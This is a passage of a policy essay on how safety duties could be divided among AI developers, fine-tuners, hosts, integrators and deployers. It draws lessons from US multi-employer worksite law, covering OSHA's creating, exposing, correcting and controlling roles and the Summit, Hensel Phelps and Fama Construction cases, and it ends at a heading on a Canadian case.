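# Dividing Safety Duties among AI Developers, Fine-Tuners and Deployers: Lessons from Multi-Employer Worksite Law

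## The AI supply chain and the idea of a shared worksite

An AI supply chain is the set of companies that train, modify, host and use an AI model. When a hospital uses a program that drafts letters to patients, one company has usually trained the underlying language model, and others may have adapted it, run it on their servers and built it into the software the hospital bought. If a letter leaves out a drug allergy, several of these companies may have had some power to prevent the mistake, but possibly none had enough. Workplace safety law has dealt with a similar arrangement for decades. On a building site or an oil well, many employers work around the same hazards, each with authority over part of the job, and legislators, courts and inspectors have had to decide what each employer must do. Whether their rules could work for AI depends first on what each company in the supply chain has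 the power to do.

### The layers of the chain

A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, trains a model on very large amounts of text and other data to set its numerical parameters, called weights, and then tests it. A fine-tuner trains the developer's model further on its own data to change how it behaves. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a company can do this without knowing how the developer built the original, and without the developer knowing how or why the company did it. A host, which may be the developer or a cloud company, runs the model on its servers and answers requests over the internet. An integrator builds the model into a product. It usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words, and may connect the model to databases,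 email or other tools. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product and decides where, on whom and under what supervision to use it.

One company often occupies several of these layers (OpenAI trains models and runs its own chatbot), and many chains have no fine-tuner. When a different company occupies each layer and the model runs as a hosted service, the companies have roughly the following powers.

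| Layer | What the company can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Its own training data, tests and failure reports; customers' traffic only if it runs the service or the host passes the traffic on | The model and the safeguards that come with it | The supply of the model; a customer's access, if it runs the service |
| Fine-tuning | Its own added data and tests, rarely the original training data | The model's behaviour, within the limits of the tools on offer | The supply of its own version |
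| Hosting | Prompts and outputs, as far as its contracts let it keep and read them | The filters around the model and the choice of versions | Any customer's access |
| Integration | Its own instructions and the data its product sends and receives | The system prompt, the tools within the model's reach, the screens | The feature in its product |
| Deployment | The setting, the people whom the output affects, and what happens to them | Who uses the product, for what, and who checks it | Use in its own organisation |

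A model's developer and its host can divide access to usage data in different ways, and the division can change quickly. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, offers models from many developers. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that only AWS staff operate, so the developer cannot see the logs, prompts or outputs. In June 2026, however, customers who wanted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS later dropped the sharing. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic does not receive the traffic of Fable 5 and its successor 5.1, but it makes human review a condition of access. AWS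 itself therefore keeps the traffic for up to 30 days and may review it. In September, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* described a third arrangement, which lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. The alerts then go to the customer, whose staff have to deal with them.

Within half a year, the job of monitoring one family of models for misuse had gone to the developer, to the host and, for some customers, to the deployer. Contract terms and account settings determined who had the job each time. A company's inability to see misuse is therefore partly a choice, and a safety rule could require a different one. Anthropic also kept some control that doesn't depend on stored records. According to its *Covered Models*, its usage policy and real-time classifiers (programs that screen requests as they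 arrive) still apply to traffic from customers who are exempt from data storage.

Visibility is also poor at the integration layer. Any organisation in the chain may add its own system prompt, and *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each can see only what it added. A hospital whose software produces a strange letter may be unable to tell whether the model or another company's instruction caused it.

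### Hosted models and open weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scale of model release that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and paid access for programmers, to the free download of weights, data and code. The important point on this scale for dividing duties is where the weights leave the developer's control. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a customer's access and withdraw the model. When it releases open weights, which anyone can download, it loses all these powers over each downloaded copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out.

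A developer can still learn a little about how its model is used once the weights are public. It can examine modified versions that people post publicly, treat abuse of comparable hosted models as a clue to what happens elsewhere, or embed a watermark or fingerprint that helps trace a copy back to its source. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these methods but acknowledges that they do not give the developer full visibility, and that watermarks and fingerprints are harder to sustain once the weights are public. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. Its remaining means of stopping a use is the licence, which is weak. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but users allegedly put its models to military purposes anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes from this episode that legal terms give little practical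 security once weights are public. One alleged breach is thin evidence for so general a conclusion, though it is hard to see how a developer could enforce a licence against users it cannot identify.

When a developer gives up these powers, they pass to whoever runs the model. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines can log every request, retrain the weights and switch the system off without asking anyone. It controls its deployment more fully than any customer of a hosted service does. So for a single installation, open weights can make it easier to say who is in charge. But the company still does not know how the developer trained the model, and nobody can repair or recall every copy when a fault is found. The company's copy may also differ from the developer's original. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), open-weight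 models more often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, often across several jurisdictions.

### The accountability horizon

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) introduced the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see along its supply chain. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with. Beyond those, it may not know who is involved or where the data goes. Its knowledge is incomplete even within the horizon, since a developer can know a customer's name and billing address without knowing what the customer's product does.

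Cobbe and colleagues discuss exam-monitoring software that a vendor sells to universities and that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. If the recognition service performs badly on some groups of people, the exam software will too. The university may learn of the fault only when students complain, and neither the university nor the vendor has the access needed to trace its cause. Risk assessment suffers from the same gap, because it requires knowledge of how a system was developed, which deployers lack, and of how people will use it, which developers lack. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows or controls enough to assess the risks reliably, and they doubt that regulation should rely on risk management in AI supply chains at all.

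That last step is open to challenge, because several companies might together complete an assessment that none could complete alone, provided that someone obliges them to share what they know. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, show the limits of such an obligation. It would deal with risks that companies keep quiet about for commercial reasons, as they often do. It would not deal with a risk that the responsible company has never noticed, or one that arises only when two companies' components interact and so stays hidden until the system is in use. Reed and colleagues add that regulation normally assumes that whoever carries on an activity understands its risks and can control them. An organisation that uses an AI system may be unable to do either.

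Until recently, evidence about real AI supply chains came mostly from case studies and maps of single platforms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, covers far more. Starting from 36 major model providers, the researchers ran Google searches for deals and partnerships month by month from November 2022 and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The resulting network contains loops. For example, Microsoft receives models from OpenAI and sells it computing power, so each company is upstream of the other. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, which puts Microsoft between the developer and the user. The links are also concentrated, with the best-connected tenth of companies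 accounting for about 80% of the ties between companies.

Cen and colleagues counted publicly reported relationships, which are a rough proxy for power over a deployed system. Because they searched in English and began with large providers, their map covers those firms in detail but includes few relationships at the far end of the chain, where hospitals and schools are. It does not show how many companies typically stand between a developer and a patient. But it supports two claims that matter for the comparison with worksites: the companies are not arranged in a simple hierarchy, and a few of them take part in a very large number of supply chains. So even when no single party is in control, the parties are not equally weak, because a large provider can change or withdraw its service on terms that a small customer has to accept.

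### Why building sites had the same problem

Workplace safety law started from the relationship between an employer and its employee. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, for example, requires each employer to protect its own employees from recognised serious hazards. This works well enough in a factory with one owner, but a construction site has a general contractor, which hires subcontractors, which may hire others.

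On a shared worksite, an electrical firm might cut an opening in a floor and leave it uncovered. A week later, a plastering firm's workers walk past it. The plastering firm owes them a safe workplace, but it did not create the danger and may lack the authority to alter another firm's work. The electrical firm created the danger but no longer has workers nearby. The general contractor could order either firm to cover the opening, but may employ no one who might fall in. A rule based only on employment would put the whole duty on the plastering firm, which can do little beyond warning its workers and keeping them away. A deployer of a hosted model is often in much the same position as the plastering firm.

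Regulators responded by basing a company's duties on its relation to the hazard as well as on whom it employs. US policy distinguishes between employers that created a hazard, those that exposed their own workers to it, those responsible for correcting it and those that controlled the site. A company may fit several of these descriptions. British and Australian statutes extend an employer's duties to people it does not employ. More than one company can therefore be at fault for the same uncovered opening.

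### Preventing harm, paying for it and shifting the cost

A company can be at fault in different senses. One is failing in its duty to prevent harm. An inspectorate, the public body that enforces safety law, can penalise a company for the uncovered opening even if nobody has fallen, and in Britain an inspector can also order the work to stop. The penalty goes to the state, and the outcome depends on what the company could and should have done.

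Liability to compensate begins with an injury, such as a plasterer's fall. Injured American workers usually receive insurance payments regardless of fault. In exchange, they mostly cannot sue their own employer, so their lawyers look to the other companies on the site. The 1970 Act leaves these compensation rules unchanged, so winning a case under the Act does not necessarily help a company in a compensation case, or vice versa.

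A contract may require the electrical firm to reimburse the general contractor for any loss that the firm's work causes. Such a clause determines which company bears the loss, but it does not ensure that openings are covered, and a company generally cannot use it to transfer its statutory duty. Contracts also matter to prevention because they can give a company powers, such as the right to halt unsafe work. A company with such a power has a harder time arguing that it could do nothing.

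AI companies rely heavily on contracts to assign responsibility. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes customers responsible for what they and their users put into a model and for what comes out, while AWS reserves the right to suspend their access. Cobbe and colleagues likewise found that providers across the industry keep broad rights to alter or cancel a service while disclaiming liability for its effects. Many providers' terms also describe them as only "processors" of data, a role with few duties under European data protection law. The EU's highest court has consistently ruled that the facts outweigh such labels, and an inspectorate would have to take the same approach.

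Compensation law is also hard to apply to AI. In US product liability, an injured person can hold every company in the chain of commerce liable and leave them to settle who finally pays. A component maker, however, is liable only if the component was itself defective, if integration made it defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in the integration. As Wang and colleagues observe, this rule assumes that a court can still tell the component from the finished product, but nobody can cleanly separate a fine-tuned model into the developer's part and the fine-tuner's.

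A duty to prevent harm avoids some of that difficulty, since an inspector needs to establish who could have acted, not apportion the weights. But someone has to know, before anyone falls through an opening, that covering it is their job. Can rules built for a physical site divide duties in that way where no single party controls the deployed system? On a site, the hazard stays in one place, the crews can see one another's work, and usually one company has the authority to stop all work. The host of a model can switch off a service but may not know what its customers have built on it, and a developer that has published its weights cannot switch off the copies that others run.

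## The US policy of four employer roles

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decides who should have covered the opening. OSHA is the part of the Department of Labor that writes workplace safety standards and inspects for violations. An inspector who finds a violation can issue a citation, a formal notice that usually carries a penalty. OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999), directive CPL 2-0.124, sets out how inspectors should decide which companies on a shared site to cite.

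An OSHA inspector first determines whether a company was a creating, exposing, correcting or controlling employer. If it was, the inspector then determines whether the company did enough to meet that role's duty. Creating, correcting and controlling employers are often exposing employers too, because they have their own workers near the hazard. OSHA wants inspectors to check for the exposing role first.

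The directive covers every industry, but it is guidance for inspectors, not a regulation. OSHA wrote in it that the policy neither adds to nor reduces employers' duties, which come from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 and the standards OSHA issues under it. States that run their own safety inspectorates do not have to adopt the policy.

### Two duties in the 1970 Act

Section 5(a) of the Act places two duties on each employer. Section 5(a)(1), the General Duty Clause, requires an employer to provide "to each of his employees" a job and a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Section 5(a)(2) requires an employer to comply with OSHA's standards, which are specific rules such as the requirement for guardrails or other fall protection on high scaffolds. It does not include the phrase "to each of his employees". The policy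 depends almost entirely on this difference, because it lets OSHA argue that a company must follow the standards to protect everybody on the site.

An employer can contest a citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent body that acts as a court for these cases. According to Zavoral's *OSHA Liability in Tort and the Threat of the Multi-Employer Doctrine*, what the government must then prove depends on the provision. For a breach of a standard, it must show that the standard applied, that the employer did not comply, that workers had access to the danger, and that the employer knew of the violation or could have known of it with reasonable diligence. Under the General Duty Clause, which sets no specific standard, it must show that the workplace contained a hazard, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death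 or serious harm, and that a feasible measure would have removed or materially reduced it.

OSHA's directive allows inspectors to cite only exposing employers under the General Duty Clause. The creating, correcting and controlling roles apply only where someone has broken a specific standard, so they would seldom apply in an industry with few such standards. If no standard covers a hazard, OSHA cannot use the policy against the company that created it or the company that ran the site, unless that company's own workers were also in danger. The law firm Keller and Heckman (2026) describes a case under the clause in which OSHA cited TCP Specialists as an exposing employer after a pipe ruptured at a well.

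### Creating and exposing employers

A creating employer is one that caused a hazardous condition that violates an OSHA standard. Employers must not create such conditions, and OSHA can cite one that does even if the only people in danger work for someone else. In one of the directive's examples, a factory owner leaves drums of a chemical uncovered despite repeated requests to cover them from the firm that services its machines, and the vapour in the air rises above the legal limit. OSHA would cite the factory owner, which could have met its obligation by covering the drums.

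An employer that creates a hazard is not always cited for it. In another example, a contractor hoisting materials onto the eighth floor of a building damages the guardrails along the edge. It has no authority to repair them, so it keeps everyone away from the edge, including other companies' workers, and informs the controlling employer, which can have them fixed. OSHA would not cite the contractor, because it protected everyone from the hazard and reported it.

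An exposing employer is one whose own workers face the hazard, like the plastering firm whose crew walks past an opening the electricians left. Its duty begins when it knows of the hazard or would have found it with reasonable diligence. It must correct the hazard if it has the authority to do so. If it doesn't, it must ask the creating or controlling employer to correct it, warn its own workers and take reasonable alternative measures to protect them. In extreme circumstances, such as imminent danger, it must take them off the job.

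OSHA worded this rule badly. An exposing employer without authority can be cited "if it fails to do each of the following", which could mean that doing any one of the three things is enough to avoid a citation. OSHA's examples rule that reading out. In one, a subcontractor cleans an area around a large permanent hole in a plant. It asks the plant's operator to install guardrails, as the standard requires, and the operator refuses. The subcontractor's workers carry on without harnesses or other personal fall protection, though providing it is feasible. OSHA would cite the subcontractor because it still had to protect its workers by other feasible means after the operator refused.

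In a companion example, unprotected rebar, the steel rods that reinforce concrete, sticks up on either side of an access ramp. An electrical subcontractor cannot cover the rods, so it repeatedly asks the general contractor to do so. It also sends its workers by another route that avoids most of the rods and tells them to keep as far from the rest as possible. Some danger remains, but OSHA would not cite the subcontractor, because it made an honest effort to get the hazard fixed and took the feasible measures within its control. An exposing employer can therefore meet its duty while its workers still face some risk, provided it has no power to remove that risk.

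### Correcting and controlling employers

A correcting employer works on the same site and in the same undertaking as the exposing employer and is responsible for correcting a hazard, usually because it has been hired to install or maintain safety equipment. It must take reasonable care to prevent and discover violations, and must correct them. OSHA's example is a carpentry firm that maintains the guardrails on a 15-storey project. The firm inspects every floor each morning and afternoon, checks the building's edge again wherever a delivery has been made, and repairs damage as soon as it finds or hears of it. After an afternoon inspection, workers moving equipment knock a guardrail loose on the sixth floor and tell nobody. An OSHA inspector arrives the next day before the morning inspection. Although the broken guardrail puts workers in danger, OSHA would not cite the firm, because it could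 not reasonably have known about the damage.

A controlling employer has general supervisory authority over the site, including the power to correct violations itself or to make others correct them. On a building site it is typically the general contractor. It too must take reasonable care to prevent and detect violations, but it owes less than a worker's own employer does. It doesn't normally have to inspect as often as the firm it has hired, or to know that firm's trade and the standards for it as well. The directive gives these factors for how often and how closely it must inspect:

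- the scale of the project
- the nature and pace of the work, including how often the number or type of hazards changes
- how much the controlling employer knows about the other company's safety history, safety practices and expertise
- a known history of violations, which normally calls for more inspections, as a first job together may do, especially at the start
- strong signs that the other company manages safety well, which can justify fewer inspections. A consistently high level of compliance is the most important sign, and others include safety meetings, training and a system of escalating penalties for breaking the rules

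One example shows how far a controlling employer may rely on a competent subcontractor. An electrical firm installs an outdoor panel box and leaves one outlet without a ground connection, a fault that nobody could see by looking. The general contractor inspects the site as often as it should. It knows from experience that the electrical firm is technically competent and runs a good safety programme, and the firm has assured it, when asked, that the equipment is safe to use. In these circumstances, OSHA would not expect the general contractor to test the outlets itself. The contractor would have a much weaker case if it knew nothing about the electrical firm.

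A controlling employer must also act on the violations it finds. OSHA gives the example of a general contractor that inspects a painting firm often enough and repeatedly sees it breaking the fall protection rules, but only points this out each time. OSHA would cite the contractor because it had no way to escalate when its warnings had no effect. Under *Secretary of Labor v. Fama Construction, LLC*, a 2023 OSHRC decision about a Georgia roofing company, a controlling employer is liable if the government shows that it did not take reasonable measures to prevent violations, or to detect and end them.

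### When the contract disclaims control

Because authority brings duties, some companies write contracts that leave the authority out, but OSHA looks at the powers a company actually has. The directive describes a construction manager whose contract says it has no right to require compliance with safety rules but lets it set schedules, decide the order of work, direct the work and settle disputes between subcontractors. One subcontractor asks to delay its work until another has finished installing guardrails. The manager's decision determines whether the first subcontractor's workers risk falling. OSHA would treat the manager as a controlling employer whatever the contract says about safety, and would cite it if it refused the request.

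A manager without such contractual powers can also be a controlling employer if it directs most of the subcontractors' work in practice. Inspectors must consult the department's lawyers before issuing a citation in either case, evidently because OSHA considers these citations harder to defend.

Suppose an architect draws up the plans, inspects the work, reports to the owner on whether it meets the contract and certifies completion. The architect tells the general contractor about hazards it notices but cannot approve or reject work or enforce anything, so OSHA would not treat it as a controlling employer. The same applies under the directive to a company that reports subcontractors' safety failings to the owner and has no other authority beyond making payments. A practical advantage is that a firm can speak up about a hazard without acquiring a supervisor's duties. However, a firm may regularly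 see hazards and have no duty under the policy to get them corrected.

OSHA comments that someone other than the architect probably has broad control over the project. That assumption is fair on a building site with a general contractor, but less safe in an AI supply chain, where several companies may be able to report a fault and none may have general authority over the others.

### How the doctrine arose

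The policy is older than the directive, and for its first few years it seemed unlikely to last. OSHA's first inspection manual, published in May 1971, covered exposing and creating employers. In January 1972 the agency went further and cited a general contractor, Gilles & Cotting, because it controlled a site where a scaffold had collapsed and killed two of a subcontractor's employees. OSHRC threw out the citation in 1973, holding that the Act's duties depended on an employment relationship. It also ruled that OSHA could not cite a subcontractor for creating a hazard that endangered only other companies' workers. In 1974 OSHA revised its manual to cover only exposing employers.

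The federal appeals courts, known as circuits, then took a different view. In *Brennan v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1975), known as *Underhill* after the construction company involved, the Second Circuit held that a company's duty under section 5(a)(2) to comply with standards did not depend on whether its own employees faced the hazard. The Seventh Circuit soon remarked, in a case whose outcome did not depend on the question, that it was far from sure a general contractor could escape liability merely because none of its own employees were in danger.

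OSHRC changed its position in two decisions of 12 May 1976. In *Anning-Johnson* it accepted that a company that creates or controls a hazard must comply with the standards even if only other contractors' workers can reach the hazard, though it acknowledged that the case did not raise this issue. In *Grossman Steel* it reasoned that the duty should extend to general contractors because they can get hazards removed, either with their own resources or through their supervision of the other firms. It would hold them responsible only for violations they "could reasonably have been expected to prevent or abate". The doctrine still limits a supervisor's duty to what it can reasonably do.

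In April 1976, the Department of Labor had asked for public comments on a proposed regulation covering creating and controlling employers. OSHRC issued these decisions before the comment period ended, and the department, which now had what it wanted, dropped the proposal. In 1979, OSHRC extended the doctrine beyond construction in *Harvey Workover*. *Ripe for Appeal* (Schumacher, 2017) cites the case in a history of the doctrine. OSHA added the correcting employer to its manual in 1981. In 1994, it restored the creating employer and included the controlling employer for the first time. The 1999 directive kept the four roles and supplied the examples.

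Because of this history, OSHA has never put the policy through the public process that federal agencies normally use to make binding rules. Zavoral regards the lack of public comment as a serious defect, and also objects that the doctrine comes close to strict liability, meaning liability without fault. The first objection has some merit, but the second does not fit OSHA's own examples, in which a guardrail contractor and a general contractor are both not cited although someone has clearly broken a standard. The second objection is more plausible for creating employers, whose duty OSHA does not define in terms of reasonable care.

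### The courts and the words "his employees"

General contractors kept challenging the policy for decades. The best-known challenge involved a college dormitory in Little Rock, Arkansas. Summit Contractors, the general contractor, had subcontracted all the work and kept only four employees on the site. Its superintendent had seen bricklayers from a firm called All Phase working on scaffolds without guardrails or fall protection two or three times, and had told the firm to fix this. Each time All Phase moved the scaffold, its workers went back to working without protection. In June 2003 an OSHA officer saw them working this way more than ten feet above the ground. OSHA cited All Phase as the exposing employer and Summit as the controlling employer.

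Summit relied on a regulation that OSHA issued in 1971, which requires a construction employer to protect "the employment and places of employment of each of his employees". It argued that "his employees" excluded any duty to other employers' employees. OSHRC agreed in a split decision in 2007. In *Elaine Chao v. Summit Contractors* (2009), the Eighth Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one, mainly on a point of grammar. The majority reasoned that "places of employment" had to add something to "employment", or it would be redundant. They concluded that an employer must protect the place where its employees work, and therefore the other people who work there.

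Under the court's reading, an employer has the duty only at places where it has employees of its own. Summit met this condition with only four employees at the site. So a company that controlled a site from a distance and employed nobody there would not have the duty.

The judges also doubted that the policy was wise. They were unsure what anyone gained from citing a general contractor that had already warned the subcontractor, and they thought the policy placed "an enormous responsibility" on general contractors, which may know less about a trade's rules than a specialist firm does. They left those concerns to Congress and the Secretary of Labor. OSHA's answer is in its example of the painting firm, where a contractor that only repeats its warnings has not used the power that made it responsible. Summit's superintendent seems to have done much the same. In 2010 OSHRC overruled its earlier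 decision and affirmed a separate citation against Summit.

The Utah Supreme Court unanimously rejected the doctrine in *Hughes General Contractors, Inc. v. Utah Labor Commission* (2014). Utah has its own workplace safety statute and inspectors. Hughes was overseeing a school project with more than 100 subcontractors when state inspectors found a masonry firm using scaffolding improperly and cited both companies. The court cancelled the citation against Hughes. Utah's Act put the general duty and the duty to comply with standards into a single sentence about each employer and its employees, and the court concluded that an employer owed both duties only to its own employees. Hughes had authority over the site, but it did not hire, dismiss or pay the masons, so it was not their employer.

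Utah's legislators restored the doctrine a year later. The Utah Legislature's *Occupational Safety and Health Regulation* (2015) split the sentence into two separately lettered duties, as in the federal Act, and allowed the state's Labor Commission to make rules for workplaces with several employers. The rule proposed in the Utah Labor Commission's *Inspections, Citations, and Proposed Penalties* (2015) would make a creating employer liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. The employer would have to alert other firms' workers promptly and remove the hazard or, if it could not, notify the controlling or correcting employer. The federal directive conveys this only through its example of the damaged guardrail.

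The Utah court also observed that federal courts had generally found the federal Act unclear and accepted the agency's reading, rather than deciding for themselves what the Act meant. That observation has become more important since, and it was true of the next big case.

In March 2015, a small firm called CVI was working on the foundations of a screen wall for a new public library in Austin, Texas. Hensel Phelps was the general contractor, and another company was between it and CVI in the chain of contracts. The crew was working beside a nearly vertical bank of unstable soil, about 12 feet high and 150 feet long, that lacked the sloping or other protection OSHA's standard required. On a rainy morning, CVI's owner, Karl Daniels, moved the crew to another part of the site. A city inspector objected, and Hensel Phelps's superintendent ordered the crew back. Daniels emailed the intermediate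 company that placing rebar in the mud and rain was "unorthodox and very dangerous", but it told CVI to comply, and he sent the crew back. That day, an OSHA officer found three workers at the foot of the bank, in full view of managers from both companies above CVI. OSHA cited CVI and Hensel Phelps.

The case shows why a duty based on employment alone can fail. CVI recognised the danger and acted on it, then gave in to a company with more power over the site. OSHA could fairly cite CVI, because an exposing employer must take its workers off the job when danger is imminent. But if OSHA could cite only the workers' own employer, the company that gave the order could not have been cited. That was the law in the Fifth Circuit, which had held in a 1981 injury case that OSHA's regulations protected only an employer's own employees. An administrative judge therefore cancelled the citation against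 Hensel Phelps. The Fifth Circuit's *Acosta v. Hensel Phelps Constr. Co* (2018) abandoned the old precedent and ruled for OSHA. In OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Hensel Phelps Construction Co* (2019), the judge imposed a modest penalty of $12,471, which the parties had agreed on in case the citation stood.

Seven other appeals courts had already rejected challenges to the policy, according to Duvall, Lanham and Vitris in *Fifth Circuit Upholds OSHA's Multi-Employer Citation Policy*. But the Fifth Circuit upheld it by deferring to OSHA's reading of the Act, according to Justia's summary of *Acosta v. Hensel Phelps Construction Co* (2018). The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright* (2024). In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit relied on its own reading of the Act to strike down an OSHA rule that made employers record work-related mental illnesses. The law firm Pillsbury thinks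 the rule might have survived under the old approach.

A company could now bring a similar argument against the multi-employer policy, but it would not necessarily win. Under *Loper Bright*, earlier decisions based on deference remain precedents. The Second Circuit ruled in *Underhill* before the deference doctrine existed, and the Eighth Circuit relied on deference only as a fallback. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) applied the directive to Fama Construction, the Georgia roofing company, in February 2026. Keller and Heckman explain that the court did not consider whether the policy was valid, because Fama had not raised that objection before OSHRC.

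### Coordination written into a standard

Under the directive, an inspector assigns roles after finding a violation, so a company has to predict how OSHA would classify it to know its duties beforehand. Some OSHA standards remove that uncertainty by naming the parties in advance and specifying what they must tell one another. The standard for confined spaces in construction, in force since August 2015, is a detailed example.

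A confined space, such as a sewer, tank or crawl space, is one that a worker can get into but not easily out of, and that isn't designed for continuous occupation. If the space may contain toxic gas, too little oxygen or another serious hazard, workers may enter it only under a permit system. The danger often arises because one company knows something that another doesn't. The property's owner may know what a tank used to hold, while the crew entering it may work for a subcontractor that has never been on the site.

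The standard divides the duties among three parties. The host employer owns or manages the property. The controlling contractor has overall responsibility for the construction work. An entry employer is any company that decides a worker it directs will enter a permit space. Before anyone goes in, the host must tell the controlling contractor where the known permit spaces are, what hazards they contain or may contain, and what precautions earlier crews took. The controlling contractor must obtain this information, add what it knows, and pass everything on to each entry employer and to any other company whose work could foreseeably create a hazard inside the space, such as one running a petrol generator near the opening.

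Each entry employer must, in turn, tell the controlling contractor what entry procedures it will follow and which hazards it expects to meet or create. If two companies will be inside at once, or if work nearby could endanger the people inside, the controlling contractor and the entry employers must coordinate. After the work, the entry employer reports what it encountered to the controlling contractor, which passes the report to the host so that the host has it for the next crew.

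The host has to share only the information it already has. Neither the host nor the controlling contractor has to enter a space to gather more, unless its own workers will be going in. A hazard that nobody has noticed would therefore not be shared, the same weakness that Reed and colleagues identified in information-sharing duties for AI. The standard guards against this by requiring each employer to have a competent person identify the confined spaces where its workers may go, and by requiring air tests before entry.

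These duties come from a specific standard, so the General Duty Clause's limit to exposing employers does not apply. A host that does not disclose a dangerous tank breaks the law even if it never sends anyone inside. If a site has no controlling contractor in overall charge, that contractor's duties pass to the host, or to whichever other employer arranged for another company's workers to do the job.

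## Control held but not used: a Georgia roofer and a Canadian city

Under the US policy, authority over a site brings duties, and staying uninvolved does not necessarily remove them. A roofing company in Georgia that kept the power to stop unsafe work but hardly ever used it lost twice in a federal appeals court. The city of Greater Sudbury, in Ontario, Canada, left a contractor to run its roadworks. The city eventually won its case, but first the Supreme Court of Canada split four to four on whether a company without control can have a duty at all.

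### A roofer that called itself a matchmaker

Fama Construction has three or four people in its office. They receive blueprints from building companies, quote a price for the roof, order the materials and offer the job to a crew of roofers, who may decline. The crew chooses its own size and hours, and Fama pays it by the square foot. In 2025 the company told the appeals court that it was "merely a matchmaker" between crews and jobs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Multi-Employer OSHA Citation Appeal Meets Eleventh Circuit Doubt* (2025). Its website, however, described it as a contractor "employing over 50 people".

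Fama had used some of these roofers for more than ten years and had good reason to know their habits. Between 2013 and 2019, OSHA inspected Fama's sites at least seven times and issued a fall protection citation every time. When it settled citations, Fama promised better training and more frequent inspections. A June 2016 settlement required a year of inspections by an outside firm, but nearly three years later OSHA had received no proof that any had taken place, according to the judge's findings published by OSHRC.

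Fama's first appeal concerned two sites where an inspector had found roofers working without fall protection or safety glasses and using ladders that were too short. The administrative judge held Fama responsible as either the roofers' actual employer or their controlling employer, and set penalties of $282,834. In *Fama Construction, LLC v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2022), two of the three Eleventh Circuit judges upheld his decision because Fama was a controlling employer. The third thought the roofers were Fama's employees and would not have considered the multi-employer policy.

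A company can control people's safety without controlling how they do their work, and the two judges required only control over safety. Fama's crews mostly organised their own days, but Fama made them attend safety training every four or five months, and a crew that refused could expect less work. It also banned them from using phones on a roof. Discipline began with a safety video and went on to fines and dismissal, although Fama had never fined anyone. A manager had once sent a worker home for not wearing a harness, and so had the owner.

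Fama breached its duty because it never looked for violations. Its managers usually visited a site before the roofing began and after it ended, so they saw unsafe work only by chance. The court found no evidence that any of them had ever gone to a site to inspect its safety. Fama argued that enforcement would have been fleeting, and that crews would have ignored it as soon as its managers left. This argument has some merit, since a crew usually finishes a house in about a day. But a few unannounced visits would have helped Fama decide which crews to hire again.

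### The owners' admission and the $50,000 supervisor

In March 2019 an OSHA inspector who had cited Fama before was driving past a townhouse development in Dawsonville, Georgia, when he saw a roofer moving packets of shingles without fall protection. Another man, on the ground, was operating a shingle elevator without a hard hat. OSHA cited Fama for both violations and for having no programme of regular site inspections, and proposed penalties of $153,778.

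Fama's owners admitted under oath that they could stop unsafe work and remove roofers from a site. OSHRC found that this power was enough to make Fama a controlling employer, despite Fama's objection that it was only a subcontractor and that the general contractor was better placed to act. A company in the middle of a chain of contracts can therefore have this role.

Fama's contract required the crew leader to carry out safety inspections, but apparently nobody was doing them. The crew leader told OSHA's inspector that he did not understand the English contract he had signed, that he had not been there that day, and that Fama was responsible for making the workers follow the rules. The builder's superintendent, further up the contracting chain, did not know that Fama used subcontractors and thought the roofers were "absolutely" Fama's employees.

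OSHRC set aside the administrative judge's first decision because he had held Fama to the duty of an exposing employer rather than the lighter duty of a controlling employer. He reconsidered under the right standard and reached the same result. If Fama had inspected some of its sites, it could have argued about how many inspections were reasonable, but it had only reminded its crews that safety was their responsibility.

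Fama's remaining defence was that it would have to hire a supervisor for $50,000 a year, which was more than its profit in each of the previous three years and would put it out of business. An employer that relies on economic infeasibility must prove that complying with the standard is impossible or would make the work impossible. It must also prove that it protected workers in some other way, or that no other way was feasible. In *Fama Construction, LLC v. U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit held that Fama had proved neither. Its tax returns showed that it could not easily afford a supervisor, but it offered no evidence that hiring one was the only way to comply, and it had tried nothing cheaper, such as using the scale of fines it already had. So the court did not have to decide whether a company must spend more than it earns on supervising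 others.

The court also did not decide whether the multi-employer policy is lawful. Fama had argued before the administrative judge that the policy misreads the 1970 Act, that OSHA had changed it without public consultation and that the definition of a controlling employer is too vague. But in its last petition to OSHRC, Fama only referred to its earlier briefs, which OSHRC's rules do not allow. The Act bars an appeals court from considering an objection that a company has not properly raised with OSHRC. Fama had lost the same arguments in the same way in 2022. The court did not publish either decision as a precedent, so its later panels are free to disagree.

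### A death in Sudbury

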